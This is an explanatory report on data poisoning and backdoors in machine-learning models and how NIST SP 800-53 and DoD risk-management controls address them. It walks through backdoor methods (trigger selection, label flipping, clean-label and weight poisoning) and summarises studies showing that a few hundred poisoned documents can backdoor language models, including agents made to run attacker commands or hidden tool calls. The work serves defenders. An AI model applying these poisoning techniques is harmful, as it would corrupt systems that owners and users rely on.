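# Training-Data Poisoning and Model Provenance under NIST SP 800-53 Security Controls

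## What are federal security controls, and which parts of an AI system must they cover?

Federal security controls are numbered requirements that United States agencies apply to their computer systems to protect them from intrusion, tampering and failure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes them in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand entries covering everything from door locks and passwords to the vetting of suppliers. Before a federal system goes into service, a senior official reviews how well it meets the applicable controls and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense (DoD) uses the same process for its own systems, including weapons.

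Much of the catalogue is based on the assumption that a system's behaviour follows from its code and settings, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Someone can change what the model does by inserting or altering training records, without changing the software. This is called data poisoning. It therefore matters whether the official who approves the system is also approving the data and the people who handled it.

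A hypothetical military program wants software to find vehicles in drone footage. It starts from an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download. The model already recognises everyday objects, but its publisher has never said exactly which pictures it was trained on. A contractor's staff draw a box around each vehicle in the program's own footage and label it as a car, a truck or an armoured vehicle. The program then fine-tunes the downloaded weights on those frames, meaning it continues training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It installs the resulting detector on a server at a ground station, where analysts watch for alerts. The program retrains the detector every month as new footage comes in.

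### The Risk Management Framework

NIST describes the approval process, the Risk Management Framework (RMF), in a companion document, SP 800-37. After preparation, such as naming the people responsible and listing the kinds of information involved, the work follows six steps: categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, and monitor.

Categorizing a system means rating the harm that would follow if its information were leaked, corrupted or unavailable. Each of the three gets a rating of low, moderate or high. Leaked footage from the vehicle detector might do moderate harm, while a corrupted detector that lets a convoy pass unseen could do much more. Civilian agencies give the whole system the highest of its three ratings. DoD keeps the ratings separate, following a rulebook for national security systems (CNSSI 1253) that draws on the same catalogue. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity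 Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) recommends that owners review a model's outputs at least at every re-authorization, in case the outputs warrant a different rating.

The system's impact rating (low, moderate or high) determines its baseline, the default set of controls from which selection starts. A control is a single requirement. SI-7, for example, requires an organization to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. "SI" stands for the control's family, System and Information Integrity. An enhancement adds to a control and is identified by a number in brackets. SI-7(6), for instance, requires cryptographic mechanisms to detect those changes. NIST's own baselines include SI-7 at moderate and high impact but not at low. None of them includes SI-7(6), so an agency that works from those baselines has it only if someone decides to add it.

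Many controls also contain blanks for the organization to fill in. In SI-7, the organization specifies which software, firmware and information its integrity verification tools must monitor. A folder of training images would ordinarily count as information, but SI-7 covers it only if the organization lists it. This step is easy to miss, and a program that skips it could pass an SI-7 assessment with its training data unprotected.

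Tailoring means adjusting a baseline to fit one system. The owner records each deviation in a security plan, and according to DoD's guide, tailoring does not permit anyone to skip steps or take on unmanageable risks. An overlay is a published adjustment of a baseline that many systems of one kind, or with one kind of risk, can share. NIST has been preparing a set of overlays for AI since 2025. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases. The vehicle detector would fall under "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI", for which NIST released an annotated outline for discussion in January 2026.

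Federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" since autumn 2026, under the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Here, "SI" means only the System and Information Integrity control family.

Engineers then install and configure what the plan calls for and document how they did it. An assessor checks each control by examining, interviewing and testing, the methods NIST sets out in another companion document, SP 800-53A. For SI-7 on the ground-station server, examining would mean reading the list of protected files and the log of past checks. Interviewing would mean asking the administrator who receives an alert and what happens next. To test the control, the assessor might change one byte in a copy of the weights file and see whether the alarm goes off. Passing these checks indicates that the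 control works, but not that the weights were sound when the tool first recorded them.

The assessor's findings go into a package with the security plan and a plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. The authorizing official reads the package and grants or refuses an authorization to operate (ATO), the formal acceptance of the risk of running the system. DoD also has a conditional ATO, which its guide prescribes when steps were skipped or the evidence is limited. The authorizing official is responsible for the residual risk, which is the risk that the controls do not remove.

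Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs, and at DoD it includes a review of the controls at least once a year. In Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026), Rachel Bondi, a technology officer at the Navy's information warfare command, compared the RMF and the ATO to a building code inspection and said a lot of the work is box-checking. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, another Navy official, Shery Thomas, said the hardest part of reform is getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval process. Over three years, the vehicle detector would go through 36 sets of weights. DoD does have a continuous ATO for systems with strong monitoring and active defence, but as of July 2025 its guide still described the criteria for AI systems to qualify as something to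 be established.

DoD, which the administration prefers to call the Department of War, announced on 24 September 2025 that it would replace the RMF with a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Department of War, 2025). DoD CIO's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, arranges the work in five phases (design, build, test, onboard, operations) and maps the old RMF steps onto them, so the change looks smaller than the announcement suggested. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the release consisted of a two-page outline and a graphic, and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), dated that November, still listed DoDI 8510.01, the instruction that requires the RMF, and Federal News Network wrote in February 2026 that DoD had yet to release its update. The six RMF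 steps are therefore still the terms to learn.

### Why the model gets no ATO of its own

An ATO covers the components inside the authorization boundary, which the organization draws around everything it will approve and defend together. When data crosses that boundary to or from another system, DoD requires an agreement specifying what data is exchanged and on whose authority.

For AI, DoD divides what lies inside the authorization boundary into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer, which consists of computing power, storage, networks and the services that run on them, goes through the full Risk Management Framework (RMF) and needs an authorization to operate (ATO). The guide states that "AI models do not need an ATO." A model instead goes through Assess and Incorporate, a variant of Assess Only, DoD's procedure for technology below the level of a whole system. The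 team determines which controls apply to the model, assesses it against them and collects the evidence. This evidence includes a list of software components, change-management and acquisition documents, scan and test results, and an account of where the model came from and how its makers trained it. It becomes part of the infrastructure's package, an assessor reviews the full package, and the authorizing official makes one decision covering both the infrastructure and the model.

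For the vehicle detector, the ground-station server has the ATO, and the server's authorization package includes a file of evidence for each month's weights. The detector's training environment also needs an authorization. If the program moved the detector onto the drone, the evidence would go into the onboard computer's own package or, if it has none, into the package that contains that computer's assessment.

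The split makes sense because a weights file has no login screen or audit log of its own, so the server that stores it must provide those protections. The guide calls this inheritance, a term from the RMF. The server can restrict access to the weights once they arrive, but it can't secure the earlier data labelling or the company that trained the original model. For those, the authorizing official depends on the Assess Only evidence, and the guide says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. The guide describes itself as tailoring guidance and best practice, says the binding policy is in DoDI 8510.01 and related instructions, and lets programs choose which of its suggested controls are appropriate and feasible.

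The guide also says that authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This division of labour works for most software, but poisoning complicates it because the same defect can affect both performance and security. If somebody tampers with a detector's training labels so that it overlooks certain trucks, the team that measures accuracy may see only a slightly imperfect model.

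### The parts that ordinary software lacks

A conventional program comes down to source code, libraries, settings and a build process, and security staff have decades of practice with all of them. The vehicle detector has those as well, plus these:

| Artifact | What it is | In the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The records that a model learns from, or that testers try it on | Frames from drone footage |
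| Labels | The answers that go with the records | The contractor's boxes and vehicle types |
| Pretrained weights | The numbers from someone else's training run | The file from a public repository |
| Fine-tuned weights | The numbers after further training on the user's own data | A new file every month |
| Training pipeline | The scripts, settings and machines that turn data and existing weights into new weights | The monthly retraining job |

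The parts of an AI system fit the controls unevenly. A reviewer can read source code and object to a specific line, but model weights are millions of numbers, and no single one reveals that the model will ignore a particular truck. Checking a data file's format does not catch a wrong label, because the label is still a valid entry. The dataset is supposed to change every month, so someone must specify which changes were authorized, and by whom, before a tool can detect unauthorized ones.

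The guide puts all of this in scope, at least in principle. It lists poisoned datasets among the threats that come with acquiring AI, calls for documents on the origin and reliability of data, and says that programs need to assess algorithms and data against controls such as SI-7. Its definitions are looser, because the passage on boundaries describes a model as an algorithm and a data set without naming the weights, though the passage on disposal does list them. The boundaries description fits a downloaded model badly, since the program has the weights but has never had the data. NIST's overlay project is more exact, naming training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components that the overlays will address.

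A newer DoD instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, moves partly in the same direction. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that teams using AI to generate or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and include that record in the software's evidence package. This rule is about coding tools, not fielded models like the vehicle detector. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the same instruction also tells DoD organizations to treat their automated software pipelines as critical infrastructure that needs authorization and monitoring. There is little reason to protect a monthly retraining job less, since it does for weights what such a pipeline does for code.

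### Integrity, provenance and trustworthy behaviour

In security work, an artifact has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which people often say a model has integrity when they mean it is sound. If the ground station computes a digital fingerprint of the weights file when the program installs it on Monday, and the fingerprint still matches on Friday, the file has integrity counting from Monday.

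Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, who held it and what they did to it. The detector's record would show that the program downloaded the original weights from a named publisher on a given date, that the contractor labelled the March footage, and that a particular training job produced the file now on the server.

The analysts care that the detector is trustworthy, meaning that it reports a truck when there is one, even if the truck's owner does not want it reported.

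Any of these can fail while the others hold. If one of the contractor's labellers marks every truck under an orange tarpaulin as empty road, the detector can learn to miss such trucks, even though the fingerprint still matches and the record is complete and accurate. Conversely, if an engineer saves the weights in a different file format, the fingerprint will no longer match, though the detector's output may not change. A model from an anonymous account with no recorded history may also work well.

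## How does poisoning work, and how much poisoned data does it take?

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. For example, a labeller can plant one in a vehicle detector by marking every truck under an orange tarpaulin as empty road, which makes the tarpaulin the trigger. The detector still finds other vehicles, so its test scores barely change. In most experiments that varied both the number of poisoned records and their share of the dataset, the number mattered far more. That number ranged from a few dozen to more than ten thousand, depending on the attack.

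### A backdoor, step by step

The attacker first picks a trigger that is rare in ordinary data and that they can produce later. An orange tarpaulin works if few trucks in the region carry one. The attacker then picks the output that should follow, in this case "no vehicle", and gets records that pair the two into the training set among thousands of correct ones. When the program trains its model on this set, the model learns to associate the tarpaulin with "no vehicle".

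Training means adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. For one record the loss is ℓ(f(x), y), where x is the image, f(x) is the detector's answer and y is the label. Training looks for weights that make the sum over all records as small as possible, and with poison in the dataset that sum has two parts:

total loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean records + Σ ℓ(f(x′), t) over the poisoned records

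Here x′ is an image that contains the trigger and t is the attacker's chosen answer. The training job reduces the total and has no mechanism for distinguishing the two parts.

The two sums mostly don't conflict, because they cover different inputs. If no clean frame shows a truck under an orange tarpaulin with the label "truck", nothing in the first sum penalises a detector that reports trucks except under orange tarpaulins, and a network with millions of weights has enough capacity to learn that exception. The attacker can therefore usually add the backdoor without causing mistakes on ordinary images, which a tester might notice. A few hundred correctly labelled trucks under orange tarpaulins would create a conflict, because the two sums would then penalise opposite outputs for the same kind of image.

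*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than benign ones, and that most of the records with low loss after training are poisoned. A likely reason is that a trigger looks much the same every time, while trucks vary. Some benign records end up with equally low loss, so a fixed cut-off doesn't separate the two groups cleanly.

### The original experiment

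Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced this attack in *BadNets* (2017), using a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a single bright pixel in one corner of each copy, and put the copies in the training set with false labels. The retrained network's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In attacks meant to make the network read one marked digit as another, it did so more than 99.9% of the time. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, which is a very large share by the standard of later work.

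Their second experiment is closer to the vehicle detector because its network both finds and classifies objects in photographs. The dataset held 8,612 images of American traffic signs, and the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. All three backdoored detectors, one for each sticker, classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. However, the bomb-sticker detector's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was only 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor, so a tester who checked each class separately would have had reason to investigate. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the backdoored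 detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues then simulated a user who downloads a poisoned sign detector and adapts it, as the drone program does with its open-weight model. They retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than one built from an unpoisoned original, but 61.6% when the trigger was present, so retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it. Next, they took the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before retraining. Accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered images and fell by about seven points on clean ones.

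### Where the attacker gets in

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2e2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces poisoning back to a 2006 attack on software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. It sorts attacks partly by goal. An availability attack ruins the model for everyone, a targeted attack changes its answers on a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor attack changes its behavior when an input contains a trigger. For deciding what to protect, knowing what the attacker must control is more useful than knowing the goal.

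In label flipping, an attacker who controls the labels attaches false ones to genuine images, as in the example of the contractor's tarpaulins. Degrading a model's overall performance this way may take a large percentage of false labels, and ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal the damage. Changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs takes far fewer. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who controls the labels simply inserts several samples with the desired label.

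In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them correctly. This suits an adversary on the ground who has no access to the contractor but can influence what the drone films. Suppose the adversary paints a distinctive pattern on empty sheds for months. The labellers correctly mark the frames as containing no vehicle, and the detector may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that no vehicle is present, wherever it appears. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than those with false labels, but auditing the labels would not reveal them.

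Timing distinguishes fine-tuning poisoning from other kinds, since its labels can be false or correct. An attacker targeting the vehicle detector would poison the monthly footage and could ignore the much larger collection used to train the downloaded model. Language models are similarly exposed during fine-tuning, since developers may gather the data from many people.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. The publisher of an open-weight model could do it, and so could anyone able to replace the file on its way to the ground station. Gu and colleagues' multiplication by 20 is a simple example. Direct editing leaves no poisoned record in the program's own dataset, so even a perfect review of the footage and labels would miss it. (Malicious code packed into a model file is a different attack, aimed at the computer that opens the file.)

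### How many records it takes

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. Earlier work on language models assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text. Percentages make large models look safe because developers train larger models on more text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is more than most attackers could plant.

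In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents as models and their datasets grow. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard dataset had about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size, and the team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

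Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model write normally unless the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. To measure this effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise above 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

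The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. In a presentation, Vassilev, the first-named author of NIST's taxonomy, put the amount needed for poisoning at about 0.001% of the data. Suppose that a security team took this figure as an alarm threshold and used it on the four models:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents that fit under 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
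| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,547 |

The alarm goes off for the smallest model and only just goes off for the next. It does not go off for the largest, even though the same poisoned documents do the same damage, and the attacker could add six times as many before reaching the limit.

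The drone program faces the same problem. Suppose 200 poisoned frames (an invented figure) are enough to change how the detector responds to tarpaulins. They make up 2% of a 10,000-frame set but only 0.2% of a 100,000-frame set. Under a contract that tolerates 1% labelling errors, the program would reject the smaller set and accept the larger. A reviewer who checks 500 random frames would expect to see ten poisoned ones in the smaller set. In the larger set, the reviewer would expect to see one and would have about a 37% chance of seeing none.

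### Why more clean data helps so little

The way models are trained partly explains this. The software usually takes a small batch of records, say 32, averages their loss, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. A poisoned record therefore contributes one thirty-second of one adjustment, and extra clean data adds more batches without shrinking that contribution. Later clean batches can erode what the model learned from the poisoned record, but slowly, because they hardly ever contain the trigger.

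An exception in *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fits this account. In some experiments, which averaged the loss over the whole dataset before every adjustment, doubling the clean data was enough to neutralise the attack. With batches of 32, some of the poisoned behaviour survived. *Pick Your Poison* attributes this survival to the random noise of small batches. Averaging over the whole dataset would also weaken the attack, because each poisoned record counts for less when every average includes twice as many clean ones. This is weak evidence about large training runs, because the datasets had only 100 or 200 clean examples before the doubling and large runs use batches anyway.

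*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't learn new features of its input, the trigger strength α that an attack needs grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data. If it can learn them, α grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must therefore become 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. The paper proposes this as a mechanism for the near-constant counts of poisoned examples in large models. However, a single neuron is much simpler than a vehicle detector, and the required strength still rises as the poisoned share falls, so the result explains only a weak dependence on that share.

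Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor alone but reliably created one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. The tarpaulin example shows why. If every training frame contains an orange tarpaulin and the label "no vehicle", nothing in the data shows which feature calls for that label, and the detector may learn to report nothing at all. If ordinary frames with ordinary labels are added, only the tarpaulin explains why the labels differ.

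### How far the 250-document result reaches

Souly and colleagues repeated the test in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a backdoor that switched the model's answers into German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these runs, the required number barely grows, rising with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they warn that other formulas would also fit.

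Other settings mattered more. When the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, since a backdoor that Llama learned at the start of fine-tuning faded almost completely after 100,000 clean examples.

The study tested simple behaviours. Gibberish is easy to measure and of limited use to an attacker, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with the leading commercial models. The study also did not show that a backdoor from the first stage of training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers did test whether further training could remove the German-language backdoor, using examples that taught the models to answer in English. With at least 100 examples, the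 attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and with 2,000 it fell close to zero on Pythia, an open model. However, these examples targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, so a defender could use this method only against misbehaviour they had thought of.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned only the pretraining data, and then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally in the names of a user's folders, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The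 poisoned models performed as well as unpoisoned ones on clean tasks.

A backdoor can survive clean post-training, and in these experiments the larger models were more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues counted a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command, so their figures can overstate how often a single attempt would work. A rare, artificial trigger had a success rate of only 10.5% on the largest model. Poisoning 0.1% of this dataset takes 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. At 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the success rate on the largest model was above zero but far too low for a reliable attack. Since every model was trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the amount of poisoned data required stays constant as datasets grow.

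*SilentCall* (2026) did vary the amount of clean data, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The backdoor was a hidden tool call, in which the model secretly runs another program. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. But no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is at least eight times the number that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker also faced an upper limit, because the model began making the hidden call without the trigger once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

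A complicated trigger requires even more poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested a backdoor meant to activate only when several specific strings appeared together in the input. When the trigger required ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 samples.

"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned samples needed barely changes as the dataset grows, if everything else stays the same. Other setups may need more or fewer than 250, so staying below that number doesn't guarantee safety. Nearly all of the counts come from language models, so for a drone-imagery detector it makes sense to measure the threshold by deliberately poisoning a copy of the training set in increasing amounts until the backdoor appears.

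### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Far fewer poisoning attacks have been confirmed in the real world than demonstrated in experiments. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. As of March 2025, they listed three documented targets.

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in several large campaigns to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. A third case involved VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused that family to be misclassified.

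After release, all three systems kept learning from material that strangers could supply. The vehicle detector does the same more slowly, learning each month from scenes that an adversary may have arranged. As NIST describes them, none of the three cases involved a secret trigger or altered weights.

The other examples in this section are demonstrations in which researchers poisoned their own models. This includes the photographed stop sign, which was a real object but was tested on a laboratory's detector. Other researchers have shown that an attacker could plant records in datasets collected from the web, but this doesn't show that anyone has done so. The shortage of confirmed backdoors is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact and its victims may notice nothing to report.

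## Which controls do the published mappings assign to these threats?

SP 800-53 has no control specifically for data poisoning or backdoors, so a program has to work out which existing controls apply. MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government), DoD and NIST have each published a list. All three lists include SI-7, the integrity control, and SR-4, which requires provenance records, but they differ on much of the rest. SR-4 is the only supply chain control on all three. It is in none of NIST's default baselines, so a program that implements only its baseline won't have it.

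### How the three organizations built their lists

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that draws on real incidents and security researchers' demonstrations. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) uses ATLAS to list threats to AI systems. It divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing power and storage), the platform (the operating system and AI software), the models and the data. For each threat, it lists SP 800-53 controls for the relevant elements and describes the residual risk. It recommends 100 controls in all for the security plans of AI systems and includes interview questions for assessors. The framework is MITRE's own view and doesn't bind any agency.

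DoD based the tables in its tailoring guide on interviews with its own experts, on ATLAS and other sources, and on analysis by its chief information officer's staff. The tables cover design and acquisition, development, deployment, and monitoring. Each phase has a list of threats and a list of controls, with one column for the infrastructure layer and another for models. DoD doesn't connect individual controls to individual threats, so a reader can tell that SI-7 is listed under development but not which attack it should stop.

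NIST started from its own taxonomy of attacks. In the annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) describes mapping each attack to controls, identifying those that the moderate baseline already supplies, and tailoring them to two examples. The examples are a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings and a model that screens job applicants. Like the vehicle detector, both keep learning from new data after deployment, though neither involves imagery or a military adversary.

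The table below compares the three documents. DoD's entries are the controls marked for models in the relevant phase. The table places NIST's controls by the attack codes NIST attached to them. NIST's candidates have no codes or guidance yet, so the table places them by subject.

| Threat | SAFE-AI | DoD guide | NIST outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | AC-14, CM-7, SC-7, SC-8, SI-4, SI-10 | Development list, including CM-3, CM-4, SA-11, SI-4, SI-7 | AC-6, CM-2, RA-5, SA-11(2); candidates SI-7, SI-10(5) |
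| Model poisoning | SR-3 | Same development list | AC-6, CM-2, RA-5, SA-11(2), SI-3(8); candidate SI-7 |
| Compromised supply of models | PM-30, SR-1 to SR-6, SR-8, SR-11 | Acquisition list, including RA-3(1), SA-4, SR-3, SR-4, SR-4(3), SR-6, SR-9 | SA-11(2); candidates SR-4, SR-11 |
| Compromised supply of training data | AT-3, SR-1, SR-4, SR-5, SR-9 | Same acquisition list | Candidates SR-4, SR-11 |
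| Backdoor insertion | SC-28, SI-3, SI-4, SI-7 for models and data; a longer list for the environment and platform | Same development list | No control with a backdoor-poisoning code |

### SAFE-AI's poisoning rows

Most of the six controls that Kressel and colleagues list against data poisoning protect the system that holds the data. SC-7 covers the network boundary, SC-8 protects data in transit, and AC-14 limits what anyone can do without logging in. CM-7 removes functions that the system doesn't need, and SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks. Only SI-10, which requires checking that inputs are valid, concerns the records themselves. These controls could help against an outsider who breaks in and swaps the detector's label files, but they would probably not catch the labeller in the tarpaulin attack, who logs in normally.

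The stated residual risk for this row is that the trusted data used to check new records may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative of what the system encounters in operation, in which case the checks won't work. For the vehicle detector, verified frames with no orange tarpaulins would not help detect the false labels.

SI-7 is missing from the data-poisoning row, though it appears under "backdoor and malware insertion" for both models and data. This is odd because the description of data poisoning uses a backdoor trigger as its example. An assessor would be told to check SI-7 for the tarpaulin attack only if they filed it under backdoors rather than data poisoning.

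The row for model poisoning contains only SR-3, which requires a process for finding and fixing weaknesses in the supply chain. The text beside it recommends restricting access to models and data, testing continually, and establishing baselines for data distributions and model performance, none of which SR-3 requires. Kressel and colleagues put some of the missing controls in the row for "loss of models", which also covers corruption of a model. These controls cover access (AC-3), least privilege (AC-6) and who may make changes (CM-5). Readers worried about someone editing a weights file therefore need to read both rows. The stated residual risk is that attacks may still go undetected despite vigilant monitoring and testing, because nobody knows all the ways to poison a model.

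Third-party training data has a separate row, which lists SR-1 (supply chain policy), SR-4, SR-5 (acquisition strategy) and AT-3 (training for people in particular roles) for the data itself, and adds SR-9 (tampering) for the platform. The accompanying text calls for a record of the data's origins, transformations and dependencies, which would suit the contractor's labels. However, it describes the danger as malicious code, which a false label doesn't contain. SR-6, which requires supplier reviews, is absent from this row but appears under third-party models, where it also covers data.

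The threat table assigns SR-4 to data, but the summary list of 100 controls marks it only for the platform and models. A team that copied its controls from the summary could therefore have provenance records for its weights but none for its footage or labels. According to Kressel and colleagues, the data supply chain may in any case be too large for these controls to catch every threat, and a trusted source may have been compromised without knowing it.

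They also consider an attacker who interferes with data collection on site. Their row for physical breaches lists only SR-9, for the environment. That control might reveal that someone had opened a drone's camera. It wouldn't help against the adversary who paints a pattern on empty sheds, because the camera and footage are genuine.

### DoD's split between infrastructure and models

The following table lists the controls from the SA, SI and SR families that appear in the guide's tables, except SI-12, which deals with retention and personal information.

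| Phase | Both layers | Models only | Infrastructure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | SA-4, SA-4(2), SA-4(3), SR-6 | SR-3, SR-4, SR-4(3), SR-9 | SR-2, SR-6(1) |
| Development | SA-4, SA-4(2), SA-4(3), SA-11, SA-11(1), SI-2, SI-4, SI-6, SI-7, SI-7(2), SI-7(3), SI-15, SI-16, SR-8 | SA-8 and its 33 enhancements, SA-9, SA-11(2), SA-22, SI-2(5), SI-2(6), SI-4(12), SI-7(1), SI-7(5), SI-7(8), SI-7(15), SI-20 | SI-7(6), SI-7(12) |
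| Deployment | SI-2, SI-3, SI-4, SI-6, SI-10, SI-15, SI-16 | SI-2(5), SI-2(6), SI-4(12), SI-10(3), SI-20 | SI-11 |
| Monitoring | None | None | None |

The acquisition row is the most useful for a downloaded model. SR-4 requires a provenance record, SR-4(3) requires the program to confirm that what it received is genuine and unaltered, and SR-9 requires a tamper protection program. DoD assigns all three to models but not to infrastructure. This makes sense because the vehicle detector's team knows much less about the origin of its base weights than about that of its server.

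The later phases are harder to follow. SI-7 appears only in development, so a program that took the tables literally would check integrity while it trained the detector and stop once the weights reached the ground station. SI-3 (malicious code protection) and SI-10 appear only in deployment, after the training environment has taken in the downloaded file and the contractor's labels. These gaps probably matter less than they seem to, because an ordinary server with a moderate baseline already has all three controls, but the team would still have to make sure the controls cover weights and datasets.

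DoD assigns cryptographic protection, SI-7(6), only to infrastructure and code authentication, SI-7(15), only to models. It gives no reason, but one possibility is that the model inherits the server's cryptographic protection.

The development list is long partly because it includes every enhancement of SA-8, a control about general design principles such as modularity and least privilege. Few of these enhancements bear directly on poisoning. SI-20, "Tainting", addresses leaks rather than poisoning, by planting marked data or similar features in a system so that a leak can be recognised. The list omits SR-11, which concerns counterfeit components, and CM-14, which requires a valid digital signature before anyone installs specified software or firmware. Kressel and colleagues include CM-14, but only for the environment and platform, so neither document uses that control to require signed weights.

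### What NIST has written so far

NIST's outline contains draft guidance for 11 controls and lists 48 more as candidates. The candidates include SI-7, SR-4, SR-11 and SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats.

Two of the controls with guidance concern configuration management. CM-2 requires a documented configuration for the system, and NIST's guidance adds data and pipeline configurations, the AI software, and model configuration files. CM-4 requires organizations to analyse changes before making them. NIST warns that a small change can significantly alter a model's behaviour and extends the analysis to the data pipeline. For the detector, this would mean considering how a new labelling rule might affect the model, as well as whether the training script still runs.

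The text for SA-15(1), on quality metrics, is more relevant to poisoned data. NIST suggests that the metrics could include acceptable levels of trust and reliability for the training data, and it expects organizations not to deploy models that miss their targets. NIST doesn't propose a way to measure trust in a dataset.

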